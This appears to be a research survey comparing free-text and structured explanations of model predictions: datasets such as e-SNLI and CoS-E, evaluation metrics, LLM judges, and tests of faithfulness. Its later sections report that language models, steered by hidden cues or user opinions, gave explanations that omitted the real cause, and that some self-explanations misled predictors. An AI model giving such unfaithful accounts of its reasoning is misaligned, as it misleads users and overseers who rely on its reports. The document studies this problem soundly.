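# Free-text and structured explanations of model predictions: cost, clarity and ease of evaluation

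## Forms of explanation and the four grounds of comparison

An explanation of a model's prediction is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Researchers call it local because it concerns one decision, not the model's behaviour as a whole. Developers use local explanations to find errors and biases, and a model's users consult them to decide whether to rely on its answers. A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences with no set form. A structured explanation also consists of words but must follow a fixed form, such as a tree of inferences, a chain of facts or a graph. The two types differ in how many exist, what they cost to make, how well people understand them and how easy they are to check.

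*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of textual explanations. Each item pairs an input and its label with an explanation of why the label fits. Researchers use these explanations as extra training data for the task itself, as examples for training models to write explanations, and as a standard for judging the explanations that models write. More than 90% of the datasets rely on human annotators, and these record why a person considers a label right. A model may reach the same label for a different reason, which causes much of the difficulty in judging explanations.

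### Highlights, free text and structure

The review sorts explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations. A highlight is a part of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that supports the label. It should be compact and also sufficient, meaning that the highlighted words alone justify the label. Some researchers also want highlights to be comprehensive, meaning that they include all the supporting evidence. In one of the article's examples, a film review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and says the writer won't waste any more words on it. The two quoted words are sufficient for the label "negative", but a comprehensive highlight would also include the remark about wasting words.

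A free-text explanation can include knowledge that is not in the input, and it can explain a decision about an image as well as one about a document.

The review describes structured explanations only loosely, as explanations that use natural language but are not entirely free-form. They have no common definition, and each dataset sets its own rules. Ye and colleagues, whose 2020 dataset is close to free text, let annotators write sentences but required them to use phrases from the question and the passage, joined by a small set of connecting expressions. QASC, a set of school science questions, attaches a chain of two facts to each question. WorldTree, also about school science, uses an average of 6.3 facts per question and links them into a graph wherever they share words. *EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) imposes more structure, limiting each node in its graphs to a phrase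 of at most three words and each edge to a relation from a fixed list. Semi-structured explanations fix an outer form, such as a series of named steps, but leave the wording inside it free.

Language models have since blurred these boundaries. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists highlights, natural language explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning as the commonly used forms. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the series of steps a language model writes before its answer. Sun describes it as free text that is usually more structured than other free-text explanations.

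### Triples, knowledge graphs and scene graphs

The smallest unit of many structured explanations is the triple, a single fact written as subject, relation and object. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). ConceptNet contains over 21 million triples of everyday facts about more than 8 million words and phrases. Its core vocabulary has only 36 relations, including IsA, PartOf, UsedFor and AtLocation.

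A collection of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects are nodes and the relations are labelled edges. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, note that researchers still dispute the definition, and adopt a broad one in which a knowledge graph is a graph of data that gathers and conveys knowledge of the real world. They also describe a limit that matters for explanations. A single edge can hold a simple statement, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but a general one, such as "all capitals are cities", needs a rule or some other more expressive notation on top of the graph.

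A scene graph applies the same idea to one picture. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) annotates more than 108,000 images with objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A picture of a couple on a park bench yields sits_on(man, bench) and sits_on(woman, bench). These triples hold only for that photograph, unlike ConceptNet's triple about dogs and tails, which is meant to hold in general. The graph for a whole image is made by merging smaller graphs that come from descriptions of its parts. Merging the graphs for "yellow fire hydrant" and "man jumping over fire hydrant" gives a man jumping over a yellow hydrant.

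### One sentence pair, explained three ways

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate their explanation formats with a pair from e-SNLI, an NLI dataset for which crowd workers wrote explanations. The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track." The hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction.

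For a contradiction, e-SNLI's annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. Highlighting "track" in the premise and "yard" in the hypothesis satisfies that rule and shows the reader which words matter, but it does not state how they relate. The reader has to infer that a dog on a track is not in a yard. Highlights also cannot explain a label that depends on something being absent, such as "no attack" for a comment that contains no personal attack.

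The free-text explanation in the dataset is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." It supplies the background knowledge that the highlight lacks, but it doesn't mention the dog or state that both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. Without that assumption, there would be no contradiction. The word "usually" also weakens the explanation, because it leaves open the possibility of a yard with a race track in it.

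The dataset contains no triples for this pair. The following ones are an illustration only, with relation names from ConceptNet:

- (race dog, AtLocation, track), from the premise
- (race dog, AtLocation, yard), from the hypothesis
- (track, DistinctFrom, yard), from background knowledge

A reader can now accept or reject each claim separately. The triples also show which claim comes from which source, which the free-text sentence does not. But the hedge "usually" is lost, because the relation has no place for it. The third triple also doesn't quite capture the sentence's meaning, since a track and a yard can be different things even if the track lies inside the yard. A negated relation, such as (track, NotAtLocation, yard), would come closer. ConceptNet's core list has no such relation, though Saha and colleagues added a negated counterpart to every relation in their own list, largely for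 this reason. The three facts contradict each other only given the principle that nothing can be in two separate places at once, and Hogan and colleagues say that a plain edge cannot hold a general statement of this sort.

### Abundance, cost, interpretability and ease of evaluation

These differences between the formats have practical consequences, which fall under four grounds of comparison.

*Abundance* is the number of explanations of a given form that exist for training and testing models. The review's tables show what was available in 2021. The selection below leaves out highlight explanations.

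| Dataset | Task | Form of explanation | Who made it | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NLI | free text | crowd workers | about 569,000 |
| VCR | commonsense questions about images | free text | crowd workers | about 290,000 |
| VQA-E | questions about images | free text | automatic conversion of captions | about 270,000 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | commonsense questions | free text | crowd workers | 10,962 |
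| QASC | science exam questions | chain of two facts | researchers and crowd workers | 9,980 |
| QED | questions about a passage | inference rules | researchers | 8,991 |
| WorldTree V2 | science exam questions | explanation graph | experts | 5,100 |
| R4C | questions about a passage | chain of facts | crowd workers | 4,588 |
| Ye and colleagues | questions about a passage | constrained sentences | crowd workers and researchers | 164 and 109 |

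Four free-text datasets in the review have more than 100,000 items, while no structured dataset with a reported size reaches 10,000. Item counts slightly understate the size of the structured datasets, because some have several explanations per item. An extension of QASC, for example, has about ten chains per question, though it deliberately includes invalid ones. Free-text datasets that researchers themselves helped to write or process are also small, the largest having 2,021 items, so part of the gap reflects who can do the work. Crowd workers can write a sentence after brief instructions, whereas several of the structured formats needed experts or the researchers themselves.

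*Construction cost* is the labour and money needed to produce one acceptable explanation, including training annotators and checking and repairing their work. Counting only the writing would make free text look cheaper than it is. VQA-E's makers avoided human work by automatically turning existing image captions into explanations. This gave them a very large dataset, but Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a finding that its explanations are notably less plausible than those of VCR, whose makers examined and trained their crowd workers.

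*Interpretability* is how well readers can understand and use an explanation. Sun treats part of this as a separate quality called utility, meaning whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as accepting a model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Interpretability depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed.

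*Ease of evaluation* is how cheaply and reliably someone can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Wiegreffe and Marasović write that free text can express anything, but that the resulting explanations are underspecified and inconsistent, and their quality is hard to control. In CoS-E, for example, the collection page checked that an explanation had at least four words and did not merely copy the question or an answer option. Yet in version 1.11, "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different items, "health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. The automatic checks did not test relevance, so it takes a reader to notice that a sentence about rivers is unrelated to the question.

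One argument for structured explanations is that people's explanations of some tasks already follow patterns. When e-SNLI was built, template-like explanations were treated as uninformative and rewritten, yet the finished dataset still largely follows 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that structure is natural to explaining NLI and that dataset builders should embrace it there. They advise researchers to first run a pilot study of how people explain a task, and to stay with free text, under better quality control, if no structure appears. Saha and colleagues make a stronger claim for graphs. A graph can be required to be connected and free of cycles, which helps control quality during collection and test what models later produce. They expect the format to carry over to NLI and other language tasks, although they tried it only on judging whether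 an argument supports or counters a belief.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Even with good quality control, "good explanation" can mean two things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, one component of a system might make a prediction and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, might produce a justification afterwards. The justification will sound like something a person would write, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the first component worked. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a printout of a model's raw weights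 is perfectly faithful, yet a human reader would learn almost nothing from it. A faithful explanation of a foolish decision should also look implausible, because it reports bad reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the model's real reasons.

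Chen and colleagues measured how far the two come apart in practice. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions and explain the answers. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect the model to call pork belly hard to find there as well. GPT-4 answered that it is not. To score an explanation *e*, the researchers collected a set *C* of related questions, asked what answer *h*(*x*) a person would infer from *e* for each question *x*, and compared it with the model's actual answer *o*(*x*):

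precision(*e*) = (number of questions *x* in *C* with *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) / (number of questions in *C*)

Questions did not count if the explanation implied no answer. The researchers then asked people to rate the plausibility of four explanations of each input. Each of the two models had written one before answering and one after. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 by one standard measure and 0.021 by another. The correlation between different annotators' plausibility ratings was 0.388 and 0.376, so noise in the ratings does not explain the lack of correlation with precision. How convincing an explanation seemed was therefore almost no guide to how well it predicted the model's behaviour. However, precision is only a proxy for faithfulness, since it depends on what a human reader can infer, and the models are old.

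Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure because researchers can ask people to rate it, but the ratings have limits. Researchers can compare a model's highlight with a human one word by word, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that free text offers no such ground truth. Several different sentences may explain the same label equally well, and e-SNLI's annotators worded their explanations of the same pair quite differently. Explanations also influence the judgement they are supposed to inform. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), 3,000 human ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs showed that people found an answer more or less plausible depending on whether it appeared with a model-written argument for or against it.

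Asking people whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning does not work. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, although its highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

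Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening on the model. A highlight is simple to test by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the prediction changes. Sun explains that this doesn't work for free text because the explanation is not part of the input. A common substitute is to insert a word that changes the prediction and check whether the new explanation mentions it. Critics reply that this measures only whether the model's outputs agree with each other. Deletion also has problems, since it assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may still predict a sentiment after experimenters have removed every word that expresses one, because it can draw on what it learned in training.

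No test conclusively settles whether an explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful it is for a given model and task. Later results fit this approach. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models corrected roughly a third of their wrong guesses about the best-performing models' behaviour when given those models' explanations.

Structure makes an explanation's form much easier to check, but someone still has to judge the content. A program can immediately confirm that a graph is connected, has no cycles and uses only permitted relations, but it would accept the false triple (yard, IsA, track) as readily as a true one. If a model writes its triples after choosing an answer, they can be well formed, true and convincing without having influenced the prediction.

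## e-SNLI: half a million explanations written freely by crowd workers

*e-SNLI*, the largest free-text dataset in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review, adds explanations to the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). SNLI contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, whose premises are photo captions. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open, which makes the pair "neutral". Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to explain these labels.

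e-SNLI uses free text partly because any user can read it and partly because workers can write it without first learning a formal language. The structured alternative cited in the paper was WorldTree, which then had explanations for 1,680 questions.

### Highlighting first, then writing

Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the label, and had to explain why the label was right. For an entailment, the explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise. For a contradiction or a neutral pair, one good reason was enough. Explanations also had to make sense on their own. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which means little to someone who has not read the pair.

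Workers first highlighted the words that mattered. For an entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop them from confusing the two sentences. They then wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words along with others, because a correct explanation has to state how the key words are connected. Automatic checks rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis.

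The researchers collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. They report 6,325 workers with an average of 860 explanations each, which would make 5.4 million explanations, about ten times too many. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the average as 86, which fits the size of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the 860 figure when they warn that a small pool of writers lets models learn the habits of individuals. An average of 86 weakens that criticism of e-SNLI but doesn't remove it, because the standard deviation is 403, so a minority of workers must have written far more than the rest.

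Camburu and colleagues do not give the cost in their account of the collection. For *COPA-SSE* (2022), a smaller dataset of semi-structured explanations, workers were paid $0.30 per explanation at first, and the best workers were later paid $0.40 each for better ones. Workers also received $0.30 for every six quality ratings, and the total spent was $8,651. At $0.30 each, one explanation for every item in e-SNLI would cost about $170,000 before fees and checking. This is a rough estimate, since a plain sentence may well cost less than a semi-structured explanation.

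The e-SNLI researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit when a worker covered only some of the required points. The error rate was 9.6% overall but 19.6% for entailments. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often justified only one part of the hypothesis. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats the premise, which leaves little to explain.

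### What the first models learned from it

The models that Camburu and colleagues trained in 2018 were small recurrent networks, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. One experiment addressed a known weakness of SNLI, that certain words in the hypothesis give away the label. A model that saw only the hypothesis could use these shortcuts to get 66% of the test labels right, but they were nearly useless for producing explanations, which scored less than 7 out of 100.

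Another model chose a label and then explained it. Its accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same model without explanations, so adding explanations barely reduced accuracy. However, only 35% of its explanations were correct, even among the pairs it had labelled correctly. A model that wrote the explanation first and then derived the label from it got 64% of its explanations right, but its label accuracy fell to 81.7%. The two models also differed in other ways, because the researchers had tuned the first for label accuracy alone and the second had an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular input words as it writes. Without attention, the model that explained first got 50% of its explanations right.

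These results did not carry over well to other kinds of text. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing, under 2% of the label-first model's explanations were correct.

For the explain-first design, the researchers also trained a network to predict the label from an explanation alone. It was right 96.8% of the time, so people's wording evidently depended heavily on the label.

### The templates that were removed and the templates that stayed

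The researchers had already found some repetitive wording and tried to remove it. They listed 56 templates, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" and "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". They then searched the dataset for explanations within ten character edits of a template and had the matches, 11% of the total, rewritten. They reasoned that a program could produce such a sentence from any pair, so it tells the reader nothing. The filter missed some cases, and *NILE* (2020), which trained a later model on e-SNLI, dropped every training example whose explanation still contained the whole premise or hypothesis.

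A year after the dataset appeared, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, identified 28 templates that still ran through it, 13 for entailment, 6 for neutral pairs and 9 for contradiction. Entailment explanations take forms such as "X is a type of Y", neutral ones "not every X is Y", and contradictions "X cannot be Y at the same time". The researchers had not asked for any of these forms and call them a natural consequence of the task and the dataset.

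"X implies Y" and "just because X doesn't mean Y" appear on both lists, but what fills the slots differs. For the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park", the explanation "A dog is in the park implies an animal is in the park" only restates the label. "A dog is a type of animal" gives the fact the label depends on, and it converts in one step to the triple (dog, IsA, animal). The objection to templates therefore holds only when whole sentences fill the slots, because a template filled with the key terms names the relation between them.

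The collection procedure probably encouraged the pattern too. Workers had to pick out key words and join them with other words, which is close to an instruction to fill in "X is a type of Y". We can't tell from e-SNLI alone how much of the pattern comes from the task and how much from the procedure. Models trained on e-SNLI learn the pattern in either case, and Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a finding that they also write template-like explanations for a related task.

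Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues used the surviving templates to search for contradictions in the explain-first model's output. They extracted X and Y from one of the model's explanations and put them into a template for a different label, so that "a dog is a type of animal" became "not every dog is an animal". A second network then used this sentence and the original premise to generate a new hypothesis that might lead the model to produce the sentence. For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

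The search began from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions, about 443 of which involved realistic hypotheses, judging by a hand-checked sample. The researchers had to skip only 2.6% of the test pairs, whose explanations had neither a negation nor a matching template. That figure makes the text look more regular than it is, since one of the templates is simply "X is Y". Still, enough of the free text had a recognisable form for a program to run a logical check on it. The check can't show which of two contradictory explanations, if either, describes how the model reached its answer.

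### CoS-E and the effect of looser controls

e-SNLI is usually contrasted with CoS-E, which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, by asking workers, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" As in e-SNLI, workers highlighted words before writing, but the checks covered only length and copying. The researchers collected one explanation per question and deleted and replaced sentences such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct".

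This allowed the recurring sentence about rivers, which a single person probably wrote. Other entries are stranger, such as one where the question is what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications".

For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 3,500 such explanations from several sources. CoS-E averaged 1.89 out of 5. ECQA, a later dataset that explains the same questions under stricter criteria, averaged 3.05. Comparing these two is fairer than comparing CoS-E with e-SNLI, where the task is different and arguably easier to explain. Explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for CommonsenseQA averaged 3.20, slightly above the human-written ones in ECQA. Bad writing was evidently not the main problem with CoS-E. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 correct the language of its explanations without adding content,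 the share that raters found well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the overall rating rose only to 2.06.

Rajani and colleagues acknowledged the noise but considered the explanations good enough to train on, and their results support this. A question-answering model scored 63.8% by itself and 72.6% when it also read explanations from a language model trained on CoS-E. These results are for version 1.0 of the dataset, whereas the counts of repeated sentences are for version 1.11. Still, a dataset can evidently improve a model's accuracy even when people find many of its explanations poor.

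### Why matching the wording fails

With hundreds of thousands of human explanations available, an obvious way to grade a model's explanation is to compare it with a human one. The standard tool was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared words and word sequences. In its simplest version, BLEU-1, the score is

BLEU-1 = (matching words / words in the new explanation) × length penalty

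where the penalty reduces the score of explanations shorter than the reference.

One e-SNLI premise describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane. The hypothesis is that the person is training his horse for a competition, and the label is neutral. The human-written reference explanation is "the person is not necessarily training his horse". The table compares it with a model-written explanation from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) and two invented ones.

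| Explanation | Correct? | Matching words | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The person is necessarily training his horse." (invented) | no | 7 of 7 | 0.87 |
| The jump may be training, but the ride may also be for pleasure (model-written, summarised here) | yes | 6 of 38 | 0.16 |
| "People also jump horses for fun." (invented) | yes | 0 of 6 | 0 |

Leaving out "not" reverses an explanation's meaning but barely changes its score, while a correct explanation worded differently scores zero. The full version of BLEU, which also compares sequences of up to four words, still scores the wrong explanation at about 0.52 and the two correct ones at zero.

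Camburu and colleagues used BLEU to compare the third human explanation of each test pair with the other two, and got a score of 22.5 out of 100. Their label-first model scored 22.4, although about two thirds of its explanations were wrong. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for judging explanations and graded them by hand.

Recognising synonyms would solve only part of the problem, because correct explanations can also give different reasons. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, gives the example of a question about whether a girl is happy. Her big smile could justify the answer "yes", and so could the goal that her team has just scored.

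The same benchmark also tests the automatic metrics on 3,566 explanations by four models, all for questions the model had answered correctly. Three people judged whether each explanation justified the answer. Spearman correlations then measure how closely the metrics' scores match these ratings. A value of 1 means both put the explanations in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

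| Metric | What it compares | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | sequences of up to four words | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| METEOR | words, allowing for synonyms and word endings | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | numerical representations of words in context | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| BLEURT | a score learned from human judgements | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |

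The best overall correlation was 0.293. The metrics did best on VQA-X, where many explanations are simple enough to guess from the answer. They did worst on VCR, where explanations are often speculative and there are more ways to explain the same thing. Their results fell in between on e-SNLI-VE, which reuses explanations from e-SNLI but replaces the premise with the original photograph. Disagreement among the three raters must have lowered all these values somewhat, but it can't explain why the same metric does so much better on one dataset than another.

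Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, found a similar gap on e-SNLI. They had crowd workers judge explanations that seven models and the original annotators had written for 100 pairs. The models' BLEU scores differed by up to 10 points, yet the highest-scoring model was not rated significantly better than any other. The human explanations ranked in the lower half on every question the raters answered. Raters did judge one ensemble's explanations correct significantly more often than those of two models with much lower BLEU scores, so the metric may detect large differences in quality. But similarity to the human explanations is a poor goal if people rate them no higher than the models' explanations.

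### People and language models as judges

For several years the practical alternative was small-scale manual grading. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes the usual practice with e-SNLI as drawing 50 to 100 explanations at random and comparing them by hand. But in *NMN-BART* (2025), Zhou, Zhou and Yu still report BLEU, a word-overlap metric, for their explanation model, alongside metrics meant to capture meaning and a small human evaluation. They argue that even the meaning-based metrics can miss relevant information that the reference lacks.

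Researchers now often use a language model to grade explanations, which requires no reference text and costs far less than human raters. Brassard and colleagues tested this on their 3,500 rated explanations with four models from 2024. GPT-4o did best, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. That is far above the 0.293 from *e-ViL*, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 3,500 explanations ranged from CoS-E's worst to carefully written ones, and large differences in quality are easier to rank.

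Models' agreement with human raters depended on the question. The best correlation was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasts the right answer with the wrong one, and 0.84 for which answer it supports. No model exceeded 0.54 for whether an explanation contains unnecessary information. Two people plus a model reached a correlation of 0.83 with the original five-person verdict, while three people reached 0.89. Adding a model to three or more human raters made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. Brassard and colleagues advise using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

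Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how far to trust these judges. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) reports that three model judges reproduced human majority votes well on 60 explanations of forecasts, but in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), no judge's scores correlated significantly with a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100), which implies only about a dozen data points, so the study could have missed a real relationship. The disagreement between its judges is more worrying. When rating how trustworthy explanations were, two of the models correlated at 0.86, while a third, Gemma3-27B, had almost no correlation with either, which a researcher using only one judge would not have noticed. *XAI-Arena* (2026) summarizes earlier work on model judges in general as showing moderate to strong correlation with people, but with results that depend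 on the prompt and the model.

Some of the disagreement comes from the criteria themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared human and model grades for explanations of how neural networks work internally. People and models agreed only moderately on whether the proposed plan for testing an explanation was sound (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People also agreed less with each other on this criterion, and the researchers dropped it as an official measure. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested judges on 24 explanations of software failures. Models and people largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but less on whether it was brief enough. The human raters were not unanimous about brevity on any item.

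Judges' weakness on length matters when they evaluate models' explanations. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) applied a fixed set of criteria to 26,000 explanations by people and six language models, and found that the models' poor explanations were poor mainly because they were not concise.

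## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

A language model can give an answer and explain it in the same reply. This free-text explanation, called a self-explanation, costs almost nothing to produce, whereas e-SNLI needed thousands of paid workers. The expense today is in checking explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that tests why a model behaved in a certain way by editing the prompt and running the model again. One investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 when a leading model conducts it, several times the $0.30 that workers were initially paid to write each explanation for COPA-SSE.

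In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote in 26 of 30 attempts that a function returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. It took this experiment to establish that the parameter names had caused the mistake.

### The hidden cues of 2023

Doubts about self-explanations grew in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to push models towards a particular answer. The models changed their answers, but gave other reasons in their explanations and didn't mention the cue. This test works only on models that follow the cue, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that newer models do so less and less often.

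The problem persists, however. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. When a user's stated opinion had changed the model's verdict on a moral question, its explanations almost never mentioned the opinion. When a cue had changed its answer to an exam question, 38% of its explanations mentioned the cue.

### Predicting a model's answer to an altered question

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. The precision score of Chen and colleagues counts how often such predictions are right, but not how many would have been right without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the difference, in four steps:

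1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.
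4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The cases come from seven datasets, covering three medical conditions, employees who might leave their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For all but the dilemmas, the altered cases are real records, because random edits can produce medically implausible patients. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 18 models to explain and five predictors.

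The main measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the predictors were right 70.37% of the time without explanations and 81.19% with them:

NSG = (0.8119 − 0.7037) / (1 − 0.7037) = 0.1082 / 0.2963 ≈ 0.365

In 1,000 predictions, that means about 296 errors without explanations and 188 with them. The reduction of 108 is net, since an explanation can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

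| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 9.3 | 33.8 |
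| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Model size mattered mainly among the smallest models. NSG rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, but in the Gemma 3 family nearly all the improvement came between the 1B and 4B models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

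### Where the gain comes from

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. The predictors expected too many answers to change. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from explanations making the original answer seem less likely to change.

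To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher. The GPT-5 family, for example, scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Across the five families, explanations from other families provided about nine tenths of the benefit of a model's own.

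The researchers attribute the remaining tenth to privileged access, information a model has about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the altered case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

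Karvonen and colleagues used another method to look for privileged access and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from the same data about itself and the other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers caution that an advantage might appear only with more training data. They also tested predictions rather than written explanations. The evidence so far suggests that any privileged access contributes little.

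The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points from explanations, whereas the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. Strong predictors have less room to improve because they are right more often without explanations, but their normalised gains are also smaller, at about 24% against 33% to 36%. Today's leading models might therefore gain less from the same explanations.

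### When explanations mislead

Averages hide some bad failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that, when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this would have expected it to go straight again when the researchers swapped the sexes, but it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

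The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

NSG also varied greatly by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. On the income questions, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not. This suggests that the misleading explanations came more from difficulty describing complicated judgements than from hiding prejudice.

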